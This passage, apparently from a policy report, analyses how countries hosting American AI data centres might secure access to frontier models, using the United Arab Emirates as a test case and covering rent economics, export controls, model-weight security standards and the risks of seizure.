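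The events of June partly support Leicht. Anthropic objected publicly, and Commerce withdrew its order after eighteen days. But successful lobbying by a company only shortens a restriction, so a host country that wants to prevent one needs a commitment from the US government.

### What existing agreements contain

The United States and Britain signed a Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. The deal depended on progress in separate trade talks, and the United States suspended it three months later. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that Washington had brought food safety standards into the negotiations. OpenAI then pulled back from Stargate UK, a data centre project announced alongside the deal, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

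In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht still considers the British deal perhaps the closest anyone has come to a full package of AI imports, and finds much of its content sensible. Merchant says the American deals with Japan and South Korea use much the same template. Merchant wants Australia's deal to stand alone so that Washington can't suspend it over another dispute.

Britain also has memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Merchant considers them stronger than Australia's memorandum with Anthropic because each includes a commitment to use AI in government. Google DeepMind also offered British scientists priority access to some of its scientific tools, the closest thing to an access clause in any of these memoranda. None of them sets terms for the wider British market. Governments generally use such memoranda to state intentions, and a customer who loses access to a model can't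 sue under one.

OpenAI has sought partnerships with individual states since May 2025 through its OpenAI for Countries programme. In July 2025 it announced Stargate Norway, a data centre near Narvik with a planned initial capacity of 230 MW, which Nscale and Aker would build. The partners said Norwegian start-ups and researchers would get priority access to the compute. This priority is a form of reserved capacity, but it includes no right to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI has since given up part of its role, and by June 2026 Leicht was describing the site as a Microsoft project. A Norwegian guarantee tied to OpenAI's tenancy would already have been at risk. The Emirati agreement is much larger, but Leicht thinks the Emirates were in no position to ask for more than chips.

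OpenAI has an A$7 billion partnership with the Australian data centre company NEXTDC. Merchant points out that NEXTDC owns the building while the models are served from Microsoft's cloud, so Australia gains little control over the models.

| Agreement | Access to models | Compute | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea | General cooperation on AI | No reserved capacity | US suspended the British deal after three months |
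| British memoranda with three developers | Use in government, some priority for scientists | OpenAI to explore investment | No terms for the wider market |
| Australian memorandum with Anthropic | Cooperation on safety, sharing of economic data | Forecasts of infrastructure needs | No commitment to deploy models in government |
| Australian memorandum with Microsoft | No parity clause | Continued investment in cloud and AI | No guaranteed capacity or price for sensitive work |
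| Stargate Norway | No parity clause | Priority for local start-ups and researchers | OpenAI reduced its role |

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any state has an enforceable guarantee of access to an American developer's future models. Leicht said in June that guaranteed access was "not yet part of" any deal but expected it to appear as countries negotiated larger data centres. Some commercial contracts are confidential and could contain such a guarantee, though a government that had won one would probably want voters to know.

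### What 10% of a gigawatt is worth

Suppose a developer takes over a 1 GW site and the host reserves 10% of it for domestic users. At the Carnegie estimate of nearly $200 million a month per 100 MW, the whole site would earn about $24 billion a year, and the reserved tenth about $2.4 billion.

Giving domestic users a discount costs the developer much more than charging them the market price. At the market price, it loses no rent and gives up only the chance to use those chips for something more profitable, such as training its next model.

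| Price for domestic users | Developer gives up each year | Share of the site's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | Nothing | 0% |
| 25% discount | $600 million | 2.5% |
| 50% discount | $1.2 billion | 5% |
| Free | $2.4 billion | 10% |

A fixed price can become an unintended discount if market prices rise. Ornn's rental price for a B200 rose by 40% in the three months to early December. If the contract had fixed the price before such a rise, the developer would be giving up nearly $1 billion a year.

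The host can't expect both a large discount and a strong guarantee. In the Carnegie model, a host whose only advantage is that its site opens a year sooner than the next-best one can charge at most about $660 million a year for a gigawatt. A 25% discount would use up nearly all of that.

When a developer withholds new models, the host's loss depends on how much more its users could do with them. To illustrate with two invented numbers, suppose domestic users with the newest models get $4.8 billion a year of benefit from the reserved chips, twice the market rent, and lose 3% of that benefit for every month their model lags behind the best one.

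| Situation | Average lag | Host's users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Every new model arrives three months late | 3 months | $0.4 billion a year |
| No new models, first year | 6 months | $0.9 billion |
| No new models, second year | 18 months | $2.6 billion |
| Users switch to published models that stay four months behind | 4 months | $0.6 billion a year |

After about 17 months without model updates, the users would get less value from the chips than the chips could earn in rent. Even a three-month delay in updates would lose them two-thirds as much as the 25% discount would save them. On these numbers, the host should care more about getting new models than about a low price.

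Another useful term, as the last row of the table suggests, would be the right to run any model on the reserved chips. It would save the host's users about $2 billion in the second year of a cut-off and cost the developer almost nothing in normal times. Its value depends on how good the published models are. Leicht expects the American lead to grow from about four months to roughly twelve. With a twelve-month lead, users would lose $1.7 billion a year even after switching to published models.

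The table also covers only users of the reserved chips. A country's other companies, which are served from data centres abroad, would lose the new models at the same time and have no local machines to switch to.

### Whether American sites would deepen Europe's dependence

*Europe 2031* was published on June 11, 2026, the day before the directive on Anthropic's models. It had placed the first American rationing of AI by country in 2029, so the directive brought it a lot of attention and criticism of its plan to build with American companies.

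Frederike Kaltheuner, who advises the AI Now Institute, makes the fullest criticism in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*. Kaltheuner calculates that Europe would need 55 GW to have 15% of the world's compute in 2031, compared with about 2 GW today. Running continuously, that capacity would use about 480 TWh of electricity a year, more than Germany used in 2024. Chips are scarce and Europe is a slow and expensive place to build, so American companies would want tax breaks, looser environmental rules and guaranteed electricity. Kaltheuner compares the result to building "a quickly depreciating factory for someone else's cars", because Europe would be running American models on American-owned machines.

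Kaltheuner also doubts that the access guarantees would hold. In the scenario, Washington halves much of Europe's compute allocation because chips are scarce, and no contract prevents it. This is a slightly unfair criticism of *Europe 2031*, because the Europe in that story never built the data centres that were supposed to deter Washington. But the draft's rationing rule limits how much frontier inference each American provider may sell to most European countries, apparently wherever the chips are, so it would have covered an American-owned site in Frankfurt too.

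Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe made a similar objection to Schaefer (2026), in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, saying that spending public capital on partnerships with American companies would give Europe "a false sense of security". Meyers would rather Europe built on its strengths in lithography, chip packaging and specialised models.

Daan Juijn, another co-author of *Europe 2031*, replies that too few European companies can build at this scale. In Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, he says European ownership would be ideal but is no longer realistic, and presents American partners as an interim solution while Europe develops its own cloud industry. The European Commission wants €200 billion of investment in data centres by 2036, an amount Juijn says the large American cloud providers spend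 in one quarter.

Negele defended the plan in a podcast debate with Kaltheuner, *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (Jahangir, 2026). Negele argued that sovereignty depends on whether someone else can take away what a country relies on, and that compute in Europe would be a bargaining chip because European governments could, in theory, shut it down. Kaltheuner replied that Europe had once believed importing Russian oil would prevent a conflict, and that governments don't always act in their economic interest.

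Kaltheuner would start by changing the market. The leading American models are tied to three large cloud providers, so European providers see too little demand to justify building their own inference capacity. Kaltheuner therefore questioned whether the same companies should be allowed to run clouds, supply models and sell applications. Negele was open to this and thought it need not conflict with building more compute.

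Hosting probably adds less to Europe's dependence than critics fear. A German company that uses Claude depends on Anthropic whether the chips are in Virginia or in Frankfurt. The dependence grows if governments make lasting concessions to get the data centre, or if European providers lose customers to American ones as a result. Kaltheuner's doubts about the guarantee are harder to answer, because its proponents have no way to hold the US government to it during a shortage.

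A contract could reduce both problems by putting the reserved share under a European operator that is free to run any model. A tenth of 55 GW would be 5.5 GW, nearly three times the capacity Kaltheuner says Europe has now. The operator would still need American chips, but it could keep using published models if it lost access to American models. According to The Future Society, foreign-owned compute in Europe might be enough for negotiating access to frontier models, while fully securing sensitive data may require a high degree of European control.

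### Buying access without hosting

Most companies pay for a subscription or connect their software to a model through the developer's programming interface (API). Leicht considers this access too unreliable for a country to depend on. The developers are young companies that often change their prices and products, and customers can rarely enforce the conditions of access. Leicht proposes that governments negotiate framework agreements that cover government use and set minimum terms for private contracts.

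In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht proposes a different remedy for each risk. To guard against rising prices, customers need software that lets them switch models easily. If developers might divert scarce compute to other uses, a country should buy from several providers with data centres in different places, because a supplier that does this can always blame the poor service on a technical problem. A complete cut-off is the hardest risk to prepare for. Leicht suggests running national security work in secure domestic data centres and keeping a weaker developer, such as France's Mistral, as a fallback for European allies.

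A country could take these measures without hosting a gigawatt data centre. At Carnegie's prices, it could rent the same 100 MW for $2.4 billion a year, divide the order among several developers, and start as soon as they had capacity available. Hosting in exchange for a 25% discount would save $600 million a year, but the country would first have to find land and electricity for a site ten times as large.

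A developer has more to lose by cutting off a country that hosts its data centres than by cutting off an ordinary customer. The customer can stop paying, but in a shortage the developer will quickly sell the capacity to someone else. Replacing a gigawatt of working data centre could take two years. Hosting is most useful to a country that can build quickly and has enough demand to use its reserved share. A small country whose users need only a few megawatts would probably do better to buy from two or three developers and keep a published model ready on machines it controls.

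## The United Arab Emirates as a test case

The United Arab Emirates has gone further than any other middle power in trading energy, money and data centre sites for American AI technology. In May 2025 the country, which has about 11 million people, agreed with the United States to build a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Since July 2026 its leading AI company, G42, has been able to buy Nvidia's best chips without applying for a licence each time. The country has made much less progress in securing guaranteed access to frontier models.

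### What the Emirates had to offer

The Emirates can get a data centre running quickly. Carnegie estimated that it would take 22 months, the shortest of its estimates, though it left out the war with Iran. Electricity is plentiful, but the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). That is roughly what the four reactors at the Barakah nuclear plant produce, so the Emirates will have to keep building power stations as well as data centres.

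The government also had a great deal of money to invest. In March 2025 it pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's GDP, so the total probably includes investments that Emirati funds would have made anyway. MGX, a state-backed investment firm, has bought stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother, is involved in most of these decisions, which makes it easier to combine them in a single offer. He is the national security adviser, controls G42 and chairs MGX.

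G42 also had ties to China that it could give up. It used Huawei equipment and held shares in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and American officials feared that advanced technology would reach China through G42. G42 sold its Chinese holdings and began removing the Huawei equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, under an agreement that the American and Emirati governments backed.

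A close ally that had never bought Chinese equipment could not have made this concession. But G42 could make it only once, and doing so left it with a worse fallback, because going back to Chinese suppliers would now be slow and would probably mean losing its American chips.

### The agreement of May 2025

President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the first phase of the campus during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such project outside the United States and names G42 as the leader of a consortium with American partners.

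Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them and American companies the rest. About 24,000 GB300s use 50 MW, so a year's imports would fill roughly 1 GW, and the full campus would take about five years to equip. G42's share would fill about 200 MW a year.

The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners. G42 therefore controls the land and buildings, while American companies control most of the chips and the services that run on them.

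In return for chips and other technology, the Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). It also promised to align its security rules with American ones and prevent anyone from diverting the chips.

The White House said that the Emirates would build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. Stargate UAE's first gigawatt costs $30 billion. At that price, matching the whole five-gigawatt campus would cost $150 billion, although the Emirates would expect to earn a return on the money. Keeping the promise would also weaken the Emirates' position in later negotiations with developers, because each data centre it financed in the United States would give them another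 place to put their chips.

### Waiting for licences

Even with the agreement, the Commerce Department had to license the chips before they could be exported. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the department had approved the first Nvidia sales under the agreement, after the Emirates made firm plans to invest matching sums in the United States. Those licences did not cover G42.

Microsoft said in November that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in the Emirates and licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's processing performance, so the two amounts together equal about 26,000 H100s, or 0.15% of the world's stock by Stanford HAI's count.

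G42 had to wait until later that month, when Commerce authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. A 200 MW site can hold about 96,000 of these chips, so 35,000 would have filled little more than a third of the campus's first stage. That was also about a third of the 100,000 a year that G42 was supposed to get under the preliminary agreement.

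### Strikes on data centres

In February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. Attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Cloud providers usually spread a service over several nearby sites so it can survive the loss of one. This works well against a fire or a power cut, but much less well against an enemy who can attack several sites at once.

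In March Iran's Revolutionary Guard also declared Middle Eastern sites linked to 18 American technology companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, legitimate targets, 凤凰网 reported. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE. It included a map of the site's location, which two people confirmed to Reuters was correct. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

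The Emirates is now redesigning the campus. The Straits Times reports that the first phase should go ahead with some extra protection, while the rest will probably be spread over several sites instead of a single area of 26 square kilometres. Officials are considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how this would affect the cost or the timetable. Several smaller sites would work well enough for inference, but a developer that wants to train one very large model might pay less for them than for one large campus.

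Insurance has become expensive as well. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. They also note that the war disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, through which building materials arrive, and may make it harder to recruit engineers. They modelled a short and a long war:

| | Short war | Long war |
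|---|---|---|
| Delay to construction | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance, as a share of capital spending | 0.5% a year | 1% a year |
| Value of an Emirati site compared with an American one | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In the model, an Emirati site was worth about 3.5% more than an American one before the war. A short war lowers the Emirati site's value by $520 million per 100 MW, about 5% of the American site's $10 billion value, and a long war lowers it by $1.1 billion. Delay alone would explain roughly half of each loss. The long war drops the Emirates to sixth of the ten countries, whereas a delay of a year and a half with no other costs would put it fourth, so insurance and building costs evidently matter a good deal too.

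Both scenarios may set insurance costs too low. If the $5 million premium buys a year's cover, an operator that spends 0.5% of its investment on premiums can insure only a tenth of that investment. Insuring all $30 billion of Stargate UAE at that rate would cost $1.5 billion a year. That figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because prices have probably fallen since the first weeks of the war and an operator might choose to carry part of the risk itself.

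Developers have not left the Gulf. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum in June said major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the region. Chips and electricity were so scarce elsewhere that developers had good reason to stay.

### A better export status

On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department moved the Emirates into Country Group A:5, the most favoured group in its export rules. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that G42, its subsidiary Core42 and American companies operating in the Emirates no longer need licences for AI chips and servers. The American companies include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

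Lawyers read the change more narrowly than the press did. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that the licence requirements remain, but the rule lets the Emirates use exceptions to them more widely. For chips, Washington must first approve each recipient by name. A private Emirati company that is not on the list must petition to be added, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*. G42 no longer has to wait for individual licences, but the Emirates as a whole still cannot buy chips freely.

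The rule also reduces the filings that some Emirati investors must make to the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026).

It is hard to tell what earned the Emirates this treatment. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, including the campaign against Iran. Freifeld reports that the rule also mentions trade and puts Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. Official statistics have put direct investment in the tens of billions, so the rule's figure probably includes other holdings or pledges. If military help was decisive, the upgrade is weak evidence that hosting data centres brings better access to technology.

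Critics suspect that the Trump family's business interests also influenced the rule. It commits the government to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, which had used a digital currency from a Trump family business for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. The White House has repeatedly denied that the family's businesses influence policy, and MGX's use of the currency does not prove that they influenced this rule.

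### What exists in December 2026

Khazna, G42's data centre company, has finished two buildings for the campus's first 200 MW and is starting to test their power, cooling and other systems before they enter service, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reports that a separate 100 MW site in the emirate of Ajman is nearly ready to hand over.

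| | Announced or permitted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI campus | 5 GW | Buildings for 200 MW finished, commissioning starting |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW, the first 200 MW due in 2026 | The same 200 MW |
| Chips for G42 | 100,000 a year in the preliminary agreement | First authorised to buy 35,000, exempt from individual licences since July |
| Microsoft's chips in the Emirates | Licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s in place by November 2025 |

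The Emirates has completed the buildings for 4% of the planned campus in about 19 months. If the first chips are running by March 2027, the project will have met Carnegie's pre-war estimate of 22 months despite the war. That would be impressive, but it would be little evidence of how quickly the Emirates can build the remaining 4.8 GW, most of which it is still redesigning.

### Access to models

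Emirati users can buy access to the leading American models, much as users in Britain or Japan can. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its data centres in the Emirates served models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had announced in May that the Emirates would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". Some news sites took this to mean that every resident would get a free ChatGPT Plus subscription, which OpenAI had not promised.

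Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says that Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the world's most advanced models. But this capacity does not give them a right to use future models. Chatham House counts access to advanced models among the concessions the Emirates won, though it does not identify any guarantee of that access. No state, including the Emirates, is known to have an enforceable guarantee, and MGX's stakes in three developers do not appear to have given the Emirates one.

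When the June 12 directive took Fable 5 offline, Emirati users lost it along with everyone else. They could still use Anthropic's older models and other developers' models, but having chips in the UAE gave them no way to restore access to Fable 5.

Four weeks after issuing the directive, the same department gave the Emirates its best export status, Country Group A:5, partly as thanks for help in a war. That status would probably not have protected Emirati users from the directive in June, because Britain, Japan and Australia already had it and the directive made no exception for them.

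G42 could fall back on running published models on its own chips. The Emirates also develops models, including the Falcon series from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, but its researchers have sometimes relied on Chinese work. K2 Think, which G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released in September 2025, builds on a published model from Alibaba. The best published models are Chinese, so the promise to cut AI ties with China could make this fallback awkward.

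### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has made a similar offer through Humain, an AI company that the Saudi sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. In November 2025 Humain received permission to buy the same number of chips as G42. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026 that Humain plans more than 6 GW of capacity and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. Humain says its plans are on schedule despite the war.

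The positions of Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have since diverged. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule on remote access restored licence requirements for chip exports to Country Group D:4. Saudi Arabia has long been in that group, but the Emirates had left it four months earlier, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Both had offered Washington energy, investment and sites for data centres, so those assets alone can't explain why the Emirates did better. The Emirates' earlier break with Chinese suppliers may have helped, as may their part in the war.

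Saudi Arabia faces some of the same physical danger. In December, MEED reported that the owner of Riyadh's Kingdom Centre tower had ordered repairs after a strike by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen.

### What another state could copy

Speed is the easiest Emirati advantage to copy, because a government can change its own rules on permits and grid connections. But a democracy will rarely move as fast as a state in which one official oversees the AI company, an investment fund and national security, because residents and courts can delay a project, often for good reasons. Building the power supply also takes time, and the Emirates began constructing the Barakah nuclear plant in 2012.

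Few countries have comparable capital. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds about $2 trillion, but its managers invest it to earn a return for Norwegians, not to make diplomatic bargains. Smaller countries could buy shares in developers, though MGX's experience suggests that a minority stake alone does not secure access to models.

Other states will find it harder to get something in return for breaking with China, because Washington now demands much of what the Emirates was once able to offer in exchange. Malaysia, for example, could offer to remove Chinese companies from its data centres, but under the November rule it already risks penalties if it tolerates their evasion of the controls. Some allies could offer military cooperation, but they do so for much weightier reasons than AI chips, and for the Emirates it brought missile attacks as well as a better export status.

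The United Arab Emirates also benefits from having a small population. Its people and businesses need only a fraction of a 5 GW campus, so it can rent out most of the capacity. A country the size of Germany would need far more of it at home.

### Valued partner or dependent buyer

Chatham House considers the Emirates "a valued partner, not a vassal state". It argues that Abu Dhabi gave up on full technological independence but used its money, energy and location to win substantial concessions. There is good evidence for this. Washington was suspicious of G42 in 2023, but three years later the company could buy chips on terms that no Saudi company enjoys. The Emirates will also own valuable buildings and power stations, and American companies will lose money if a dispute shuts them down.

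The same facts can also be read as showing that the Emirates depends on the United States more than the United States depends on it. The Emirates agreed to finance American data centres as large as its own and to leave about four-fifths of the imported chips to American companies. G42 needs new chips every few years and can buy them only while the United States keeps it on a list of approved buyers. Chatham House itself warns that junior partners have few options if the superpower's priorities change. The United States would lose much less from a break, since even the full campus would be only 1.7% of the 300 GW of AI compute that the AI Futures Project forecasts for 2030.

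The Emirates seems more like a partner than a customer on chips, since it obtained something valuable that others wanted and did not get. But it is an ordinary customer for models, though one with unusually large data centres. It may also have asked for too little. In 2025 it lacked chips, and nobody had yet seen Washington switch off a model. Most of the campus is still unbuilt, so the Emirates could make equal access to models a condition for building the next gigawatt, provided developers still want to build there when the redesign is finished.

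## How a host's bargaining power can be undone

An American developer that uses a data centre abroad can reduce its dependence on the host. It can install its next chips in another country, move its work there, or keep its best models out of the host's data centre. The US government can also order the developer to stop serving local users, or impose trade penalties on the host. Some of these measures work within hours and others take years, so a host needs a different defence against each.

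### Letting the chips age

Owners usually replace AI servers after three to six years. Fortune (2026) reports that the large cloud companies spread the cost over five or six years in their accounts, but it quotes an analyst who thinks the hardware loses its economic value in about three. Amazon cut the estimated useful life of some servers from six years to five in January 2025 because AI technology was advancing faster, according to the filings in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*.

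An operator can leave cheaply each time its computing equipment is due for replacement. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion. If computing equipment makes up 80% of that, as in the Carnegie study, it costs $40 billion. The table assumes that the equipment loses its value evenly over four years, and the buildings and electrical systems over twenty.

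| Time since the site opened | Equipment | Buildings and electrical systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | $40 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| 2 years | $20 billion | $9 billion | $29 billion |
| 3 years | $10 billion | $8.5 billion | $18.5 billion |
| 4 years, before new chips | $0 | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| 4 years, after new chips | $40 billion | $8 billion | $48 billion |

A host does not regain its bargaining power if the operator puts its next chips in another country or Washington refuses to license their export. Washington has already restricted China in this way, allowing sales of the H200 while Nvidia was selling better chips elsewhere. There is no public case of Washington doing this to punish an ally.

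Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Amazon rented out an A100 for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and that the same chip now earns between $1.02 and $1.58. Running it costs about $0.40 an hour. Shutting it down for an hour would therefore have cost the owner about $3.70 in 2020 and would cost about $0.90 now, although the chip works as well as ever. Rajgopal (2026) notes in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a chip can be economically obsolete while still running.

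Scarcity slows this decline. The cloud provider CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029. *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* (Tom's Hardware) attributes the demand for old chips partly to a shortage of power.

A host's best protection is the grid connection, which doesn't become obsolete as chips do. The contract could require the operator to keep the site's chips within one generation of those at its newest American site, and let the host give the connection to another company if it doesn't. This should protect the host if a developer loses interest, but not if the US bans chip exports to the whole country, because the next tenant couldn't get chips either.

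### Orders and rerouted work

An order to an American company takes effect fastest. Buying Anthropic's models through a cloud platform did not protect customers in June because, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain, the legal duty fell on Anthropic.

A host can prepare by having an operator outside American control ready to run other models. The European Commission recently looked for such operators when it bought cloud services worth up to €180 million. Three of the four winners met a standard under which a non-EU party cannot block the service, according to *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, a brief from ICLE, a think tank that opposes strict sovereignty rules. SemiAnalysis, which ranks AI cloud providers in tiers, estimates that training a model costs about 15% more in total on a third-tier cluster than on a second-tier one. That extra cost is reasonable as insurance, but only one of the Commission's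 four suppliers appears in the top three tiers.

A developer can also move its work without being ordered to. It can redirect users' requests within minutes if another site has room, though moving a gigawatt of work during a shortage could take many months. OpenAI's reduced role in Stargate Norway shows that a host can lose its intended partner before a site is full.

The host can ask for a long contract under which the developer pays whether or not it uses the chips. Developers seem to pay a lot to avoid such commitments. In the figures Cape Fear Advisors collected, contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million per megawatt a year, and five-year contracts between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. The chips, services and signing dates differ, so flexibility explains only part of the gap. A host that wants a developer to stay for five years should still expect much lower annual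 rent.

### Tariffs and other retaliation

The United States can retaliate in areas that have nothing to do with data centres. The Future Society notes that Washington threatened tariffs when the European Commission enforced its digital rules against American companies. In August 2025 President Trump also threatened to restrict chip exports to countries that tax or regulate American technology companies. Such threats can work quickly. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

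A host could easily lose more from tariffs than it gains from a data centre. If it exports $100 billion of goods a year to the United States, one extra percentage point of tariff adds $1 billion a year in duties, though American buyers would bear part of that. The most a host can charge for opening a gigawatt site a year early is about $660 million a year.

Hosts can make retaliation less likely by applying the same conditions to operators of every nationality and by publishing them before companies invest. Larger hosts can also threaten to respond. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law, allows it to restrict trade in services, investment and access to public contracts, but a qualified majority of member states must first agree that another country is coercing them.

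### Keeping model weights out of insecure buildings

A developer may refuse to put its best models in a host's data centre because someone could steal the weights. It can refuse before the first chip arrives, and the host may struggle to tell a real concern from an excuse. The concern is often real. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) identifies foreign states and insiders as threats to frontier training sites, which hold weights, algorithms and training data in one place.

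The usual yardstick is a set of five security levels that RAND (2024) defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Good industry practice, with weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Guarded or locked data centres, searches for unauthorised devices, tightly restricted access to weights |
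| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, weights encrypted even during use, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when serving users, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Limits on outgoing data work because weights are so large. Suppose a model has 2.8 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, and the building's outgoing connection carries 10 megabits per second. A thief would need

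2.8 trillion × 8 ÷ 10 million ≈ 2.2 million seconds,

or 26 days, to copy the whole model, while text answers to users need very little capacity.

The highest security level, SL5, takes years to prepare for. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), calls for shielded buildings modelled on those used for American classified intelligence, chips with their own security hardware, and thoroughly vetted staff. They warn that developers cannot add these features at short notice, and they aim to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

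RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that companies could build SL5 sites for inference with proven technology. However, limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make these sites unsuitable for most commercial services.

A host could build one small section to this standard for government work and the rest to a lower standard. It should agree with the developer on the security level and an independent assessor before construction, so that the developer has to install its models if the site passes. It can also refuse rules stricter than those the developer follows at home. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were only between SL2 and SL3.

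A host government also has to convince the developer that it won't take the weights itself. If it has talked publicly about seizing data centres, the developer has a good reason to keep its weights elsewhere.

### Seizure or shutdown as a last resort

A government can shut a data centre by cutting off its electricity, or seize it and try to run it. By the Carnegie study's estimates, shutting a gigawatt site would cost the operator up to $2 billion a month in revenue until it found capacity elsewhere. The host would lose tax revenue and any capacity reserved for local users.

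A host that seized the site would probably have to run published models on the chips, since the developer could delete its own. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed how useful old hardware can be. They built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, a chip released in 2018, and ran it for a year. It served a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and by March 2026 building a copy would have cost about $22,000. But they had to write their own software for it, and the old chips used far more energy per word than new ones.

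Spare parts would not be an immediate problem. Zeoli cites an American research cluster whose operators replaced H100s at a rate of 0.82% a year. At that rate, a seized site with 50,000 chips would lose about 2,000 in five years. The data cover only 146 days and leave out cooling and networking equipment, so losses could be higher. Cao and colleagues kept 10% extra chips for their much older cluster. Chips in France's Jean Zay supercomputer run intensively for five to six years and more lightly for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

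Software support lasts about as long. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from its main programming software after eight years. A seized site could probably serve domestic users for five years or more unless someone disabled it remotely. Its resale value would fall faster. The price of an A100 has dropped by 84% since 2020, and that of a V100 by 99.4% since 2018.

Seizing a foreign-owned company can backfire. In September 2025 the Netherlands took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner was moving technology to China. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which package most of its chips, and carmakers warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order seven weeks after issuing it. A government that seized an American-owned data centre would have a similar problem, because it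 would not control the models, the software or the supply of new chips.

Even a small risk of seizure makes a country less attractive to investors. Suppose a site would earn the same amount every year for twelve years, and an investor discounts future income by 6% a year. If the investor also sees a 1% chance each year that the government will take the site without compensation, the site's value to the investor falls by 5.6%. The Carnegie study estimates about the same loss from opening a year late, so this risk could cancel the whole benefit of building a year faster. With a 5% chance each year, the value falls by about a quarter.

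Investors can accept more risk if they recover their money quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that a new data centre typically earns back its initial cost within a few quarters. At the five-year contract prices above, however, the owner of a site that cost $50 million per megawatt would need between 2.7 and 5.2 years to recover that cost, before counting running costs.

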